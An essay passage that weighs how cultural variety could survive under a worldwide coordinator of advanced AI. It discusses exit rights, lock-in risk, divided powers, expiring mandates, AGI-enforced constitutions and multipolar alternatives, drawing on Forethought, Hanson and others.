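Closed borders and filtered information protect a community from an aggressive outside culture, but they also suppress dissent, keep members from learning about alternatives, and can trap them in the community. Aaron Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem in his section of *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026). If every community closes itself off, the world stays varied but people everywhere lose the freedom to choose, while one culture may absorb the rest if they all open up.

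A community could survive even if its members are free to leave. Suppose 60% of each generation stays. If couples have two children on average, the community shrinks by 40% a generation, to 22% of its original size after three. If they have four, it grows by 20% a generation. It could also replace the members it loses with converts. Freedom to leave therefore favors cultures with large families or wide appeal.

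Advanced technology could make a right to exit meaningless. Ramsahoye suggests that a state might one day create members who never want to leave. The right would still exist, but nobody would use it. An outside observer could not easily tell such a community from one whose members were simply happy there.

### The commitment problem

To protect variety, a worldwide coordinator would need enough power to stop one community from conquering another or holding its own members captive. With that power, it could also impose one way of life on every community. If it broke its promises, it would not face foreign pressure or lose people and investment to other countries, as a national government might.

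Variety could end even under a well-meaning coordinator. Suppose forty regions use a school system that seems to work better than the one in the other ten. Officials who care about the children in those ten regions have a good reason to move them to the leading system. They might then do the same with health care, and later with family law. Each decision could be reasonable, but together they would remove the alternatives that might have revealed a mistake.

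Even a small risk of an irreversible decision becomes a large risk over a long period. If leaders have a 5% chance of permanently ending variety in any given decade, variety has a 60% chance of lasting a century but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. For variety to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the risk would have to stay below about 0.7% a decade. These figures would be much less alarming if people could restore variety after losing it, so keeping a decision to end variety reversible may matter as much as preventing it.

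Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains why variety, once lost, could become harder to restore. In the past, rulers died, the next generation held different values, and new technologies or foreign rivals upset old arrangements. Advanced AI might remove these sources of change. Rulers could live far longer or leave AI systems to carry out their wishes, and they could shape the values of later generations.

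Control could also build on itself. Leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On this view, the point of no return could come long before anyone has a way to hold power forever, or even intends to.

### Could the coordinator bind itself?

One way to protect variety is to divide the coordinator's powers. *How to make the future better* suggests buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it. How much this helps depends on whether the branches act independently. Suppose three branches must all agree before the coordinator can end variety, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing in a given decade. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.1%. If they all follow the same AI adviser, it could be as high as 10%.

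Exit rights partly protect people from their own community, but not from the coordinator that guarantees those rights. People who leave also need somewhere to go. Ramsahoye notes that existing states own almost all land, so a group that dislikes every available society has nowhere to start a new one. He would let a world federation intervene, without violence, against communities that trap their members. That power is probably necessary, but a coordinator that wanted uniformity could accuse any unusual community of trapping people. It would be safer to have a court that the coordinator does not appoint judge such accusations, provided the coordinator obeyed its rulings.

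Expiry dates force leaders to ask again for their powers. Forethought recommends that an international AGI project begin under interim rules that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organization Intelsat did. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that a global convention given a month to write a constitution might use that month to agree on temporary rules for a year, by which time people would know more about what to do next. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that a world sliding gradually into lock-in could also look like a series of ever longer temporary arrangements.

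An expiry date on the coordinator's powers is credible only if someone else can take over when it arrives. If the coordinator still controls every army and data center on the last day, it can renew its own powers. The date is more credible if member countries keep enough of their own forces, experts and AI systems to manage without the coordinator.

Making everything temporary also has a drawback. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some agreements are possible only while the future is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. A promise to protect minority cultures may be one of them. Countries might all sign it while none knows which will end up strongest, but once that is clear, the strongest would have little reason to sign.

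Constitutional limits could preserve such a promise. In the past, people have had to interpret and enforce constitutions, and they could choose not to. Forethought describes how AGI might do this work instead. A government would train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal, then give the AGI authority over military and police AI. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from their purpose.

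A permanent constitution would be the strongest commitment available, and so the most dangerous to get wrong. A badly written definition of a "community" or a "free choice" could last as long as the constitution itself. Even a sensible rule may work badly later. Forethought would fix each country's share of votes so that none could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, human or digital, but it admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. A narrow constitution that protected only exit, free information and a workable way to amend it would have fewer clauses to get wrong. But anyone who wanted to end variety would then have an obvious target in the power to amend.

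### Several coordinators instead of one

These limits would be easier to trust if other powers were as strong as the coordinator. In a multipolar order, several independent powers share control of advanced AI. They could compare their results, take in one another's dissidents and resist a neighbor that tried to impose its ways on everyone. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that a single government for such a diverse world would have to override many groups and might undermine useful competition between states.

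Hanson suspects that a system without competition may decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that large software systems and legal codes tend to become tangled and hard to change, and that empires rise and fall. By contrast, biospheres and industries with many different firms keep producing new things. He leaves open which group a world government would resemble, and these analogies cannot settle the question. But if a worldwide coordinator decayed, everyone could decline with it, whereas today other empires can replace one that decays.

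*Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes a broader case for having several powers. A single power might fix its values permanently, attract ruthless people to the top and give attackers one decisive target. Rivals who expected it to take over the world might attack first. The essay also lists the dangers of a multipolar order. Many groups could gain access to biological weapons or powerful cyberattacks, one power might keep trying to defeat the others, and competition could push all the powers into choices that none of them wanted.

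The risk of catastrophe is the strongest reason to prefer a single authority. If ten independent powers each had a 1% chance per century of causing a global disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 10%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom a commenter quotes in a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, writes that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers. He adds that the strength of this argument depends on how likely civilization is to be vulnerable in this way.

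Several coordinators would not guarantee variety either. Rivals sometimes copy the leader to survive. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that by 1870 countries were copying Britain for fear of what would happen if they didn't, and that this helps explain why people worldwide wear suits and play soccer. A world of several powers could also become too stable. Forethought notes that if defense became much easier than attack, each power might hold its territory forever. The world would then stay varied, but people in the worst places might have no prospect of rescue or reform.

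A compromise would give a worldwide body authority only over dangers that cross every border, such as engineered pandemics, and leave everything else to several independent powers. Hanson asks whether keeping global institutions simple and separate would be enough to prevent decay, and the same design might help preserve variety. The body's inspectors would need access to laboratories and data centers everywhere, which it could use to take more power. But its members would have their own governments, armed forces and AI systems, so it would be easier to resist than a coordinator that already ran everything.
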